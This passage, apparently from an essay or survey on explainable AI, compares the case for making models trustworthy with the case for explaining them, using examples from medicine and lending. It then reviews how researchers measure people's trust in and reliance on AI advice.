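If trust is this unclear, researchers could aim to make models trustworthy instead. Kästner, Langer and colleagues (2021) recommend this to engineers in *On the Relation of Trust and Explainability*. They collected a page of quotations from papers that assume explainability is a suitable way to promote trust, and contrasted them with several studies in which explanations had no effect on trust or reduced it. The mixed results didn't surprise them, because an explanation can't raise trust that is already at its maximum, can't do much for someone who doesn't understand it, and may reveal a fault.

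An explanation that reveals a model's faults fails only if the goal is to increase trust regardless of how good the model is. Kästner and colleagues distinguish a company that wants more people to use its product from a society that wants reliable technology to receive the trust it deserves. Exposing a bad model works against the company's goal but helps society achieve its own.

They give three reasons for putting trustworthiness first. Designers have much more control over how a system works than over how people feel about it, which also depends on advertising, past experience and friends' opinions. A trustworthy system that nobody trusts will usually do less harm than an untrustworthy one that people rely on, such as a racist risk-assessment tool used by a judge. People also tend to lose trust in a bad system when it fails, but can come to trust a good one over time. The argument about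 control seems the strongest. The one about harm is less complete, since a trustworthy system may do no good if people refuse to use it, as the paper mills found with their automatic controllers.

Kästner and colleagues define a system as trustworthy to a person in a given context if it works properly there and the person would be justified in believing that it does, should they come to believe it. A new cancer detector might therefore be trustworthy to the engineer who understands it but not to an oncologist who has no insight into it. Explanations can give the oncologist grounds for a belief that she would otherwise hold blindly, so they may contribute to trustworthiness even where they do not increase trust.

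This makes the connection partly a matter of definition. A hospital could make a detector more trustworthy to the oncologist by sending her accurate documentation, even if the detector found no more tumours than before. Test results might also justify her belief, so the definition doesn't show that she needs an explanation. Kästner and colleagues deliberately leave "works properly" vague. They say a hiring system has to be fair to work properly, even if nobody listed fairness as a requirement. They also acknowledge that it is unclear how to measure trustworthiness reliably.

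The vagueness is now in the specification rather than the user's attitude, which makes it easier to resolve. A bank, its regulator and its customers can argue openly about whether a lending model may use postcodes, and once they agree, someone can check whether it does. If they rule it out, a developer who uses an explanation to find and remove a postcode rule makes the model comply more closely with its contract, even if no applicant ever hears about the change.

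## Does a model with a good record need explaining?

Once a bank and its regulator have agreed on what a lending model must do, they could check its outputs without looking inside it. People already depend on many devices this way. *Trust in AI* (Shen, 2022) notes that doctors trust electrocardiogram machines without knowing how they work, and that heart patients check their pulse after getting a pacemaker but gradually learn to trust the device. Several philosophers argue that testing can justify depending on an AI model in the same way. In Jacovi and colleagues' terms, they think extrinsic trust is enough.

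### Believing a process nobody can follow

Computer simulations raised this problem before neural networks did. A simulation of an epidemic goes through far more steps than anyone could check, a condition philosophers call epistemic opacity. If people had to check every step to be justified in believing a result, nobody could justifiably believe the results of such simulations. Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, reject that requirement and propose computational reliabilism instead. On this view, a researcher is justified in believing a simulation's result if the simulation is reliable, meaning that it tends to produce true results.

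They adapt the idea from the philosopher Alvin Goldman, who used the example of an espresso machine. A good cup from a reliable machine makes a good cup tomorrow more likely, while a good cup from an unreliable machine is just luck. Goldman's theory doesn't require the drinker to know that the machine is reliable. Durán and Formanek do want researchers to have reasons for thinking their methods reliable, and they accept four kinds of evidence:

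- Verification and validation. Verification checks that the program correctly solves the mathematical model behind it, and validation compares its results with measurements of the real world.
- Robustness analysis. Researchers build several different models and look for results they all share. Two simulations of an epidemic in Italy, for instance, agreed closely on when infections would peak, though one had 5 to 10 per cent more of the population falling ill.
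- The history of the techniques used, including their failures.
- Expert knowledge, which Durán and Formanek consider rather weak evidence on its own, because experts can be idiosyncratic.

They don't say how much each kind should count, and they admit they can't say where the chain of reasons ends. Someone who checks a simulation with a mathematical procedure needs a reason to trust the procedure, and so on.

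Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, apply the theory to medicine. They argue that if a system that calculates chemotherapy doses is reliable, medical staff are justified in believing its doses are right, even though they can't follow the calculation. They add that an explanation wouldn't remove the opacity. When a second program produces a heat map to show how the first works, the doctor needs a reason to believe the second program, which may be just as opaque.

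This objection seems inconsistent with Durán and Jongsma's own theory. If a good record can justify belief in an opaque diagnosis, it can also justify belief in an opaque explanation, provided somebody has tested whether the explanations are faithful. The objection also doesn't apply when the model is itself a short list of rules. Durán and Jongsma later call transparency "necessary, although not sufficient" for establishing that a black box is reliable, which is hard to reconcile with their claim that computational reliabilism doesn't require it.

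### What counts as a good record?

Reliabilists mean more by reliability than a high test score. Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, discusses a neural network that two computer scientists, Wu and Zhang, trained in 2016 to tell criminals from non-criminals by their faces. They used more than 1,850 ID photographs, about 1,120 of which showed people with no convictions. The network's AUC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen criminal above a randomly chosen non-criminal, was 0.954. Guessing would score 0.5. When Wu and Zhang retrained the network with randomly assigned labels, its accuracy fell to 48 per cent, which suggests that it had originally found a real pattern in the photographs.

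Durán still judges the network unreliable. Who counts as a criminal depends on laws and social conditions, and no accepted body of knowledge connects being a criminal to the distance between a person's eyes. Besides technical performance, he therefore asks for evidence that developers have built sound scientific concepts into a model, with help from experts in the field, and that a wider community has debated, tested and replicated the results.

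Durán's verdict seems right, but accepting it means granting much of the case for explaining models. If a score of 0.954 isn't enough, somebody has to judge whether the pattern behind the score makes sense, and it helps to know what the pattern is. Durán allows in a footnote that a post-hoc explanation might reveal that the network had ignored everything scientifically relevant. However, someone who trusts only testing could reach the same verdict without an explanation, by trying the network on photographs from other countries and cameras. Durán also wonders whether its accuracy would hold on larger and more diverse datasets.

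He accepts that a model may be reliable in one place and not in another. His example is IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments. He says it succeeded in the United States, though he notes reports that IBM's claims were inflated. In South Korea and Denmark, only a fraction of its outputs matched or came close to the local clinicians' best judgement. The clinicians could have been wrong, but we can't conclude that from Watson's record in the United States.

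Even a perfect record leaves room for failure. Suppose a model makes no serious errors on $n$ test cases, drawn at random from the patients it will serve. If its true error rate is $p$, the chance of such a clean run is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5 per cent and solving for $p$ gives

$$p\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

so after 3,000 clean cases a hospital can be fairly confident that the rate is below 1 in 1,000. But if only 30 of those patients were children, then for children it can only rule out rates above about 1 in 10. The calculation also fails if the hospital buys a new scanner that changes the images, or if the model behaves differently when someone is testing it. And it treats all errors alike, although a face-recognition system that nearly always identifies the right suspect might still send one innocent person to prison.

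### Medicines that worked before anyone knew why

Doctors prescribed aspirin as a painkiller for nearly a century without understanding its mechanism. They have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century and are still uncertain why it works. But plausible explanations have led doctors to harm patients. Surgeons long favoured radical mastectomy for breast cancer on the theory that removing as much tissue as possible would make the cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials eventually showed that the theory was false. In another trial, researchers gave high doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A to people at high risk of lung cancer, but stopped early because those taking the supplements were getting more cancer and dying at a higher rate than those who weren't.

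Defenders of black-box models argue that when theories are this uncertain, careful testing is worth more than an explanation of how something works. They are right about medicine, but the comparison with models is weaker because the tests are different. In a drug trial, researchers treat some patients and not others, and compare the results. Developers usually test a model by comparing its outputs with answers already on file, which doesn't change anyone's treatment. To hold a model to the same standard, a hospital would have to run a trial in which doctors used it, and measure whether their patients did better. The more careful defenders ask for such trials, and would restrict each model to the tasks it has passed. The analogy therefore supports clinical trials of AI much better than it supports relying on test scores.

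Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam make a related case in *The False Hope of Current Approaches to Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (2021) for preferring thorough validation across many patients to explanations of single cases. A heat map on a chest scan shows which region mattered to the output, but not what the model picked up there or whether it was a sound basis for a diagnosis. The doctor has to guess, and she may well assume the model used the same evidence she would have. Validation doesn't show whether the model is right about a particular patient either, but it is less likely to give her false confidence about that patient.

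Some writers share Lipton's worry about giving up accuracy for transparency, and have called a preference for readable models a "lethal prejudice". Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022), in *The virtues of interpretable medical AI*, reply that a model's accuracy benefits patients only if clinicians act on its output. In the earlier example, the opaque model detects 95 of every 100 cancers and the readable one detects 90. Suppose that doctors detect 80 on their own, always follow the readable model, and follow the opaque one in a random half of cases. They will then detect about 88 with the opaque model and 90 with the readable one. This reply depends on how doctors behave, which a hospital might change through training.

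### Pneumonia and asthma

The best-known case for readable models comes from a mid-1990s study that compared machine-learning methods for predicting which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and send the others home with antibiotics. The most accurate method was a neural network, with an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simple linear method. But Rich Caruana, who worked on the study, and his colleagues decided that the network wasn't safe to use on patients and used logistic regression instead.

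Caruana (2017) recounts that they were alarmed by another method in the comparison, which produced readable if-then rules, including one that patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying. Asthmatics in the data did die less often than other patients, because doctors considered asthmatics with pneumonia to be at very high risk, treated them aggressively and often sent them to intensive care. Asthmatics also tended to seek help sooner, which further lowered their risk.

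Testing on held-out records couldn't expose the problem, because those patients had received the same kind of care. Suppose that 5 per cent of asthmatics die with intensive care and 20 per cent would die if sent home, while 10 per cent of other patients die. The model learns a 5 per cent risk for asthmatics, which matches the test records only because doctors had not been following the model's advice. If the hospital then uses the model to decide whom to send home, it sends the asthmatics home, and 20 per cent of them die instead of 5 per cent.

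About twenty years later, Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, returned to the problem with a more powerful kind of readable model, a generalized additive model with pairwise terms. It has the form

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}=\beta_0+\sum_i f_i(x_i)+\sum_{i,j}f_{ij}(x_i,x_j)$$

where $p$ is the predicted probability of death, $\beta_0$ is a constant, and each $x_i$ is a fact about the patient, such as her age or whether she has asthma. Each $f_i$ is a curve learned from the data, and the $f_{ij}$ cover a limited number of pairs of facts that matter in combination. Because the model simply adds these terms together, a doctor can plot each one and see how far it raises or lowers the risk. If a term looks dangerous, she can have it edited or removed.

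The new model had learned the asthma pattern, and also that chest pain and heart disease lowered the risk. In an abstract for the science society AAAS, *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, Caruana says he believes the old neural network had learned these patterns too. Nobody knew at the time, because the rule-based method hadn't produced rules about them. Correcting the network only for asthma would have left the other two patterns in place.

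Some defenders of black boxes argue instead that the prediction was correct, because asthmatics who got the usual care really were less likely to die. The hospital needed to know who would die without that care, which couldn't be learned from the records. If the researchers had asked what their data could support, they would have seen the danger without a readable model. That is true, but the danger is much easier to see after reading the asthma rule. Heart disease was in the same data, and for two decades apparently nobody thought to ask about it.

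The case also poses a problem for robustness analysis. The rule-based method and the additive model agreed about asthma, and the neural network probably did too, but only because all three had learned from patients who received the same kind of care. Agreement between models counts as evidence only if the models differ in their data as well as their design. Since nobody had examined the neural network's inner workings, the case supports building readable models more directly than it supports explaining opaque ones.

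### Could testing do the same job?

The philosopher Maya Krishnan, in *Against Interpretability* (2020), argues that people want interpretability for the sake of other ends, which they can reach by other means. To prevent discrimination, for example, a bank can compare how often its model wrongly refuses men and women, even if it doesn't know how the model works. Shen argues similarly that developers can find bugs by looking for bad outputs and usually fix them by retraining, and that scientists can test hypotheses by comparing how well different models fit the data.

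Shen also offers something close to a proof that interpretability isn't necessary for trust. He treats trustworthiness as the probability that a model will fulfil a contract (an idea he takes from Jacovi and colleagues), given the available evidence about its behaviour. He then ranks people by their access to the model:

| Level | Access to the model |
|---|---|
| 0 | Unaware that it exists |
| 1 | Aware of it, with limited ability to run it |
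| 2 | Able to run it at will, as a black box |
| 3 | Able to run it at will and to understand its internals |

Someone at level 2 can run the model on any data and any task, so she can collect whatever evidence she needs about its behaviour. Level 2 is therefore sufficient without an understanding of the model's internals.

The conclusion follows if she can state the contract as something a computer could calculate from the model's outputs, and if she has suitable data. Shen acknowledges that in practice this may take enormous effort. For pneumonia, she would have needed to know what happens to asthmatics who don't get intensive care, and running the model could not have shown her that. She could still have run the same patient through the model twice, with and without asthma, and noticed that asthma lowered the predicted risk, which any doctor would have found suspicious.

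But that experiment is very close to an explanation. LIME probes a model in much the same way and also needs only level 2 access. Shen says that such methods use level 2 access to approximate answers to level 3 questions. So part of the disagreement is about terminology. Under Shen's classification, a hospital that switches the asthma entry on and off is testing a black box, while Ribeiro and colleagues would say that it is explaining a prediction.

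Shen also claims that trust requires running the model and that interpretability alone is not enough. This is plausible for complicated models, since software engineers also test large programs instead of relying on reading the code. But he concedes that knowing the internals can be enough when the model and the contract are both simple. For example, a person could probably trust a three-line rule for granting library cards after only reading it.

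His more useful point is that explanations are better for ruling models out than for certifying them. He cites an image classifier that used spoons to recognise chocolate sauce, since the two often appeared together in its training photographs. Anyone who learns this can predict, without testing new photographs, that the classifier will do badly on sauce without a spoon. Finding a dozen sensible reasons behind its outputs, however, wouldn't guarantee that it would work. The snow in the wolf photographs and the asthma rule are also evidence against the models that used them. A model with a good record may therefore be worth explaining, to look for faults that the testers didn't think of.

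### Using readable models instead

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues for avoiding the problem by using models that people can read directly, instead of black boxes, for important decisions. "Explanations must be wrong", she writes, because an explanation that matched the original model perfectly would be the original model. Babic and colleagues draw the same distinction between a readable model and a readable approximation of an opaque one, according to HealthExec's *Explainable AI’s pros ‘not what they appear’*. With an approximation, the opaque model still makes the decisions.

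"Wrong" is too strong, since a summary can leave things out and still be accurate about what it includes. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* argues that even approximate explanations can help clinicians understand a system, justify their decisions and make fewer mistakes when using it. But Rudin's position doesn't depend on that sentence. If a readable model performs as well as the black box, a hospital that chooses the black box and then explains it adds a source of error for no benefit.

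Whether readable models perform as well as complex ones depends on the task. Caruana, in *Intelligible Machine Learning for HealthCare*, reports that additive models are often as accurate as fully complex ones, and Rudin makes a similar case for predicting whether offenders will be arrested again. In both cases the inputs are tables of facts such as age and medical or criminal history. Shen points out that transparent models haven't matched the best results on many other important tasks, such as analysing microscope images or generating text. Durán and Jongsma worry that insisting on readable models could defeat the purpose of using AI. That worry is much more serious for a scan with millions of pixels than for a table of forty facts about a patient, where it seems misplaced.

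### What does the bank owe a refused applicant?

Durán and Jongsma think that a model's reliability justifies a doctor in believing its output, but not in acting on it. Suppose a reliable model indicates that a premature baby has a raised risk of sepsis, a dangerous infection. One doctor gives antibiotics immediately. Another waits for symptoms, because antibiotics have side effects and the baby may never fall ill. Both are putting safety first, and the model's record can't determine which harm they should risk. Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021), in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, find some of Durán and Jongsma's arguments compelling but still fear, among other things, that black boxes prevent accountability and make bias harder to detect.

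Durán and Jongsma reply to one such worry, that opaque models undermine patients' autonomy. A model might rank treatments by how much they extend life when the patient cares more about avoiding pain, but a perfectly readable model could do the same. In both cases, the remedy is for her doctor to offer several treatments and discuss the risks of each, which doesn't require explaining the algorithm.

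A loan applicant is in a different position, because she can't disregard a refusal, only contest it. If the bank tells her that its model is right 96 per cent of the time, she still doesn't know whether her own refusal was correct. If it tells her that her existing debts counted most against her, she can check the figure and may find that it includes a loan she has already repaid. In the US, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires lenders to identify the main factors when they deny credit. Shen notes that the European "right to explanation" is narrower than people often suppose, because it covers only decisions based solely on automated processing.

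The bank could also let her find the mistake by showing her its whole file on her or by having an employee redo the decision. An unfaithful explanation would be worse than none, because she would spend her appeal disputing a figure that hadn't affected the decision. Durán and Jongsma also mention the argument that people generally accept after-the-fact explanations from human decision-makers, so it may be unfair to demand more of a machine. That is a good reason not to demand a full technical account, but a loan officer who refused to give any reason and cited an excellent record instead would not satisfy many applicants.

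The applicant may accept that every figure is correct and that people from her postcode default more often, and still object to the bank's counting her postcode against her. She can't make that objection unless she knows that the bank used it. A better accuracy record wouldn't address her objection, because she isn't disputing the model's accuracy.

In a 2025 review of the arguments about medical AI, Blackman found a compelling case against black boxes that act autonomously, but not against every system that lacks explainability. Evidence could settle much of the wider dispute, such as whether a readable model can match an opaque one on a particular task, or whether a model's record in one hospital holds in another. But it can't determine how many extra errors are worth accepting so that people can have reasons. Suppose an opaque model wrongly refuses 40 of every 1,000 loan applicants and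 a readable one wrongly refuses 45. Someone who cares only about avoiding mistakes will choose the opaque model, while someone who thinks the bank owes every refused applicant a reason may accept the five extra mistakes, and further testing wouldn't prove her wrong.

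## How is trust in a model measured?

A researcher who says that explanations improve trust is making a claim about people, and to support it she has to test the explanations on some. Few researchers do. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, searched the Scopus database and found 18,254 papers on explainable or interpretable AI. Only 253 of them mentioned some kind of test on people in the title or abstract. The team read those, set 16 aside as off topic, and found that 128 had tested their explanations on people, which is 0.7 per cent of the total. (MIT Lincoln Laboratory, where the team works, gives the number as 126 in its news item.)

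The true share of papers that tested their methods with people is probably higher, because the search terms would catch "user evaluation" or "human experiment" in an abstract but not "user study", which is what many researchers call such a test. An earlier survey of 300 papers from top conferences, which Suh and colleagues cite, found that one in five had evaluated their methods with users. Suh and colleagues reply that even a tenfold error in their search would bring the share to only 7 per cent. Some of the 128 tests they found were poor. Thirteen papers don't report how many people took part, and many of the tests consisted only of asking participants whether they found the method explainable, or whether they preferred it to an obviously worse one.

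### Asking people

Most researchers who measure trust in AI use a questionnaire; *To Trust or Distrust AI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate of 89 per cent. The most popular questionnaire is a scale that Jian, Bisantz and Drury published in 2000 for automation in general. A participant uses a system, or watches it work, and then rates 12 statements about it. Seven are favourable, such as "the system is dependable", and five are unfavourable.

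Some researchers reverse the unfavourable ratings and average all 12 into a single trust score. Others average the trust and distrust ratings separately. Jian and colleagues had treated trust and distrust as opposite ends of a single scale, because people who rated a system high on one tended to rate it low on the other. Scharowski and colleagues tested this with 1,485 people who watched interactions with a trustworthy and an untrustworthy AI. They found that a single score fitted the answers poorly and that only the two-score version was acceptable.

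Combining favourable and unfavourable statements into one score can hide large differences in opinion. On a seven-point scale, a radiologist with no opinion of the model who gives every statement a 4 gets a combined score of 4. Her colleague thinks the model is superb on adults and dangerous on children, so she gives every statement a 6. Reversing her answers to the five unfavourable statements turns those 6s into 2s, which gives her a combined score of 4.3, almost the same as the first radiologist's.

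In more than half of publications, researchers adapt the questionnaires they borrow, for instance by replacing "the system" with "the artificial intelligence", and they rarely check whether the new version still measures the same thing. Hoffman and colleagues created a scale for explainable AI, drawing on Jian's and two others. Their review of earlier scales, in *Metrics for Explainable AI* (2018), includes one with only two questions: whether the user trusts the machine and whether she is prepared to rely on it.

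Miller (2022), in *Are we measuring trust correctly in explainability, interpretability, and transparency research?*, makes two criticisms of how researchers use these scales. Most studies don't establish how good the model is, so readers can't tell whether an average rating of 5 out of 7 reflects warranted trust or too much trust. The scales also measure what people report, which he calls perceived trust, rather than demonstrated trust (called reliance here), which people show by depending on the machine.

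### Watching what people do

The simplest behavioural measure is agreement, the share of a person's final answers that match the model's. It includes answers the person would have reached without the model. For example, if a radiologist and a model are each right on 90 per cent of yes-or-no scans and err independently, they are both right on 81 per cent and both wrong on 1 per cent. They therefore agree on 82 per cent of scans even if the radiologist never looks at the model's output.

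To remove this overlap, researchers ask for two answers. The participant answers alone, sees the model's advice, and may then change her answer. The switch fraction is the share of initial disagreements in which she switches to the model's answer. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) points out that neither agreement nor switching accounts for whether the model was right. A participant who always adopts the model's answer scores 100 per cent even when the advice is bad.

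The two-answer procedure may also change the behaviour it is meant to record. A doctor who has just given a diagnosis has a reason to defend it. Results from such a study may not apply to doctors whose software flags a scan before they open it, because they may never form a view of their own.

When the answer is a number, researchers can calculate the weight of advice:

$$\text{weight of advice}=\frac{\text{final estimate}-\text{first estimate}}{\text{advice}-\text{first estimate}}$$

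Weight of advice measures how far a person moves from their first estimate toward the model's. If a doctor expects a patient to stay in hospital for 4 days, the model predicts 10, and she settles on 7, she has moved 3 of the 6 days between the two estimates, so the weight is 3/6, or 0.5. (The appendix to Raees and Papangelis's review prints this fraction upside down.) The weight is 0 if she ignores the prediction and 1 if she adopts it, and it is undefined if the prediction matches her first estimate. An average of 0.5 could mean that all the doctors went halfway, or that half adopted the advice and half ignored it. The weight also doesn't depend on whether the prediction was accurate, so this doctor's is 0.5 whether the patient goes home after 4 days or after 10.

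### Predicting the model's output

Another approach is to test whether people can predict the model's output. Each participant sees an input, with or without an explanation, and guesses the output, and the score is the share of correct guesses. This tests understanding more than trust, but it is a reasonable test if trust depends on being able to anticipate the model, as Jacovi and colleagues hold.

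Schuff, Adel and Vu (2026), in *Perceived System Predictability*, compared such guesses with how predictable people felt the model was. Two hundred online workers tried to predict how a model would rate the sentiment of sentences. Some saw a heat map over the words, some the same information as a bar chart, and some no explanation. The researchers also added random noise to some versions of the model. Participants predicted the noisy versions less accurately but rated them as no less predictable. Heat maps made the model feel more predictable than bar charts did, but the type of explanation had no detectable effect on how well people predicted its ratings.

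In the same experiment's trust questionnaire, people reported less trust in the model with heat maps than with bar charts or no explanation. A researcher who used only one of the two questionnaires could therefore have reported either that heat maps did better than bar charts or that they did worse. After controlling for the other factors, Schuff and colleagues found that people who reported more trust were worse at predicting the model.

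Overlap between a person's own answers and the model's can also inflate prediction scores. The radiologist who is right on 90 per cent of scans could "predict" 82 per cent of the model's outputs by reading the scans herself. Researchers can reduce this effect by separately scoring the cases where the model is wrong, because a radiologist's correct answer would mispredict the model there. Even a perfect score doesn't show that a person can tell whether the model is right. A dermatologist who knows that the model will call a lesion harmless still has to work out whether it is.

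### Measuring trust in bits

Schmidt and Biessmann (2019), in *Quantifying Interpretability and Trust in Machine Learning Systems*, tried to build a single measure that combines speed and agreement. They hired workers on Mechanical Turk to label film reviews as positive or negative, and to sort books into nine categories. Some workers saw plain text. Others saw three highlighted words, chosen either by LIME or by COVAR, a simpler method that picks words whose presence goes together with the model's predictions. The workers never saw the predictions themselves. Schmidt and Biessmann reasoned that the better the highlights conveyed the model's decision, the faster and more closely people's answers would match it. They called the resulting score the information transfer rate:

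$$\text{ITR}=\frac{I(H,M)}{t},\qquad I(H,M)=\sum_{h,m}p(h,m)\log_2\frac{p(h,m)}{p(h)\,p(m)}$$

Here $h$ is a person's answer, $m$ is the model's, and $t$ is the average time per answer in seconds. The mutual information $I$ measures how much one learns about the model's answer from the person's. It is zero if the two are unrelated, and one bit if they always match and the two possible answers are equally common. On film reviews the rate was 0.020 bits per second without highlights, 0.045 with LIME and 0.072 with COVAR.

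To turn this into a measure of trust, Schmidt and Biessmann divided it by the same rate calculated for the true answers, $Y$:

$$\bar T=\frac{I(H,M)/t}{I(H,Y)/t}$$

A value above 1 means that people's answers follow the model more closely than they follow the truth. For film reviews, the value was 0.713 without highlights, 0.961 with LIME and 1.215 with COVAR, and the researchers concluded that COVAR made the workers trust the model too much. But COVAR also raised the workers' accuracy from 78.0 to 84.5 per cent, even though they adopted more of the model's mistakes.

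The measure is ingenious, but I-values and their ratio have odd properties. Schmidt and Biessmann say that the trust coefficient accounts for time, but in their definition the same $t$ appears in the numerator and denominator and cancels. Mutual information also doesn't distinguish a person who always agrees with a yes-or-no model from one who always gives the opposite answer, since in both cases the model's answer can be inferred from the person's.

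A score of 1 isn't ideal either, although Miller describes it as perfectly calibrated trust. Suppose half the reviews are positive and the model is right on 90 per cent of each kind. Its answers carry about 0.53 bits of information about the correct labels. Someone who copies the model scores 1/0.53, or about 1.9. Someone who labels every review correctly scores about 0.53, which on Miller's reading means she distrusts the model too much.

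Miller objects that the coefficient measures agreement rather than trust, because nobody in the experiment chose whether to rely on the model. One could object more strongly that the workers didn't know there was a model, so it is hard to see how they could have trusted it.

### Why people's answers and actions differ

Questionnaires only partly predict behaviour, so researchers cannot treat the two measures as interchangeable. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) finds a correlation of 0.425 between how far people said they relied on an AI system and how often they followed its recommendation. Squaring that gives 0.18, so people's statements accounted for about 18 per cent of the variation in what they did. A researcher who knew only the questionnaire scores would often be wrong about who followed the advice.

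People's stated trust in a model may differ from how much they rely on it, for several reasons. Questionnaires measure trust in the model in general, but people decide whether to rely on it one case at a time. A doctor who rates her trust in a model 6 out of 7 may still overrule it for a patient she has known for years. Reliance also depends on how confident people are of managing without the model. A student who has little faith in a chatbot may follow it on a question she can't answer herself. An online worker paid per task may accept every suggestion because checking takes time. Raees and Papangelis note that people can express high trust in a system that merely agrees with them, in which case it hasn't changed what they do.

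When hospital staff use a model to look for tumours, their behaviour is a better guide than a questionnaire to whether they will miss any. The questionnaire may be more useful for predicting whether they will still use the model next year. Miller would collect both, because he thinks it would be a bad result if an explanation led people to rely more on a model they said they didn't trust.

### Appropriate reliance as two ratios

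Schemmer and colleagues proposed a behavioural measure in 2023 that does take account of who is right. For them, reliance is appropriate when a person can tell correct advice from incorrect advice and acts on the difference. They use the two-answer procedure and calculate two ratios, which *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) sets out:

$$\text{relative AI reliance}=\frac{\text{cases where she switches to the right answer}}{\text{cases where she was first wrong and the model right}}$$

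$$\text{relative self-reliance}=\frac{\text{cases where she keeps the right answer}}{\text{cases where she was first right and the model wrong}}$$

Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance would both be 1 for someone who always knew when to follow the model's advice and when to keep their own answer. A person who always follows the model scores 1 on relative AI reliance and 0 on relative self-reliance, and a person who never follows it scores the reverse.

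An invented example shows why measuring trust in a model takes two numbers. A doctor makes yes-or-no decisions with a model's help, and she and the model initially disagree on 40 cases. The model is right in 30 of them, and she is right in the other 10. She reviews the cases without explanations, and a second doctor of the same ability reviews them with explanations.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
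|---|---|---|
| Switched when the model was right | 15 of 30 | 27 of 30 |
| Held firm when the model was wrong | 6 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Ended in agreement with the model | 19 of 40 | 35 of 40 |
| Ended with the correct answer | 21 of 40 | 29 of 40 |

Measuring agreement would show that explanations nearly doubled reliance on the model, and measuring accuracy would show eight more correct answers. Both findings would be correct, but neither would show that people resisted only 2 in 10 of the model's errors, down from 6 in 10.

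The gain in accuracy depends on how often the model is right when it disagrees with the doctors. If the model had been wrong in 30 of the disagreements and right in 10, and the doctors had switched at the same rates, correct answers would have fallen from 23 to 15. With 20 of each, the explanations would not have changed the total. Explanations that helped everyone in the experiment could therefore reduce accuracy in a hospital whose doctors are better or whose patients are harder for the model.

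The ratios also show whether explanations helped the doctor tell good advice from bad. With explanations, the share of cases in which she switched rose from 50 to 90 per cent when the model was right, and from 40 to 80 per cent when it was wrong. The gap stayed at 10 points, so by this simple comparison the explanations made her switch much more often but did not make her better at choosing when to switch.

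In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples produced higher relative AI reliance than feature attributions alone, but lower relative self-reliance than no explanation. The estimates are imprecise, and the fall in self-reliance could be anywhere from 1.0 to 24.6 per cent.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) uses a related score that counts following right advice and overriding wrong advice as successes. Explanations in ordinary sentences raised the score by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But their effect on people's willingness to follow the model didn't differ between right and wrong advice, so the paper warns against reading the gain as better judgement. When a model is usually right, anything that makes people more likely to follow it tends to raise such a score.

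The ratios also have limits. They leave out every case where the person's first answer and the model's answer are both right or both wrong, though an explanation could lead someone to abandon a correct answer that matched the model's. Calculating them requires the true answer, which a hospital may not learn for years. A good model makes few errors, so relative self-reliance is often calculated from only a few cases. With 10 cases, one changed answer moves it by 10 percentage points. Researchers can add more of the model's errors to the test, but participants then see a worse model than the one people would use, and may become more suspicious of it.

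### One outcome, three names

Raees and Papangelis reviewed how researchers measure appropriate reliance. They kept 22 peer-reviewed studies from 729 search results, most published between 2023 and 2025. They left out studies that reported only accuracy, agreement or switching, so these 22 are among the more careful ones, but they still don't all use the same measures. Sixteen report the accuracy of final decisions, 13 report over-reliance, 10 relative AI reliance, 9 relative self-reliance and 8 agreement.

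The terminology is also unsettled. The 22 studies use three different terms for cases like the 27 in which the doctor was wrong, the model was right and she switched to its answer. Ten studies use what Raees and Papangelis call the traditional view, which defines such cases as appropriate reliance. Ten follow Schemmer and colleagues, who call them correct AI reliance. The other two focus on whether the technology's dominance over the user is beneficial or harmful, and they classify these cases as "beneficial over-reliance".

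Two papers can use the same name for measures they calculate differently. If over-reliance is the share of wrong advice that a person follows, the doctor with explanations over-relied in 8 cases out of 10, or 80 per cent. The formula in Raees and Papangelis's appendix divides the same 8 cases by all 40 initial disagreements, which gives 20 per cent. A reader would need to check the denominators before comparing rates from two papers.

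The results are also hard to apply to experts, because 20 of the 22 studies used novices. Novices are a fair substitute for someone consulting an app at home, but their responses don't show how a radiologist would handle a scan. Seven of the studies used a simulated AI instead of a working model. None of these ratios describes a developer's decision about whether to release a model, because the developer isn't taking advice on single cases.

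### Varying the model

Schemmer and colleagues' ratios compare cases where one model is right with cases where it is wrong. Miller argues that researchers testing whether explanations calibrate trust should also vary the quality of the model. His argument applies an idea from his work with Jacovi and others, that trust is warranted only if the model's trustworthiness causes it.

Many studies measure only whether explanations raise trust in an accurate model, which doesn't show whether they help people tell a good model from a bad one. Suppose explanations raise the average trust rating of a model that is right 90 per cent of the time from 4 to 5. The researcher then gives the same kind of explanation to people using a degraded copy that is right only 60 per cent of the time. If their ratings also rise from 4 to 5, the explanations raise trust regardless of accuracy. If the ratings fall to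 3, people are using the explanations to distinguish the two models.

Miller describes several designs by other researchers. In one, from Huber and colleagues, participants get to know two AI agents of different quality, with or without explanations, and then choose which should do each of a series of new tasks, without seeing the agents' answers. If the explanations work, people should pick the better agent more often. This is fairly close to a developer's choice between two versions of a model, since she also has to decide before seeing most of what the chosen version will do.

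A participant in that experiment might prefer the better of two agents even when she would do best to use neither. In another design, each participant meets only one agent and chooses between relying on it and doing the task herself. Hussein and colleagues combined parts of both designs. Their participants worked with a good agent and a bad one in turn, could always do the task themselves, and filled in trust questionnaires during the experiment. The researchers could then estimate how much of the effect of an agent's quality on reliance came from changes in reported trust.

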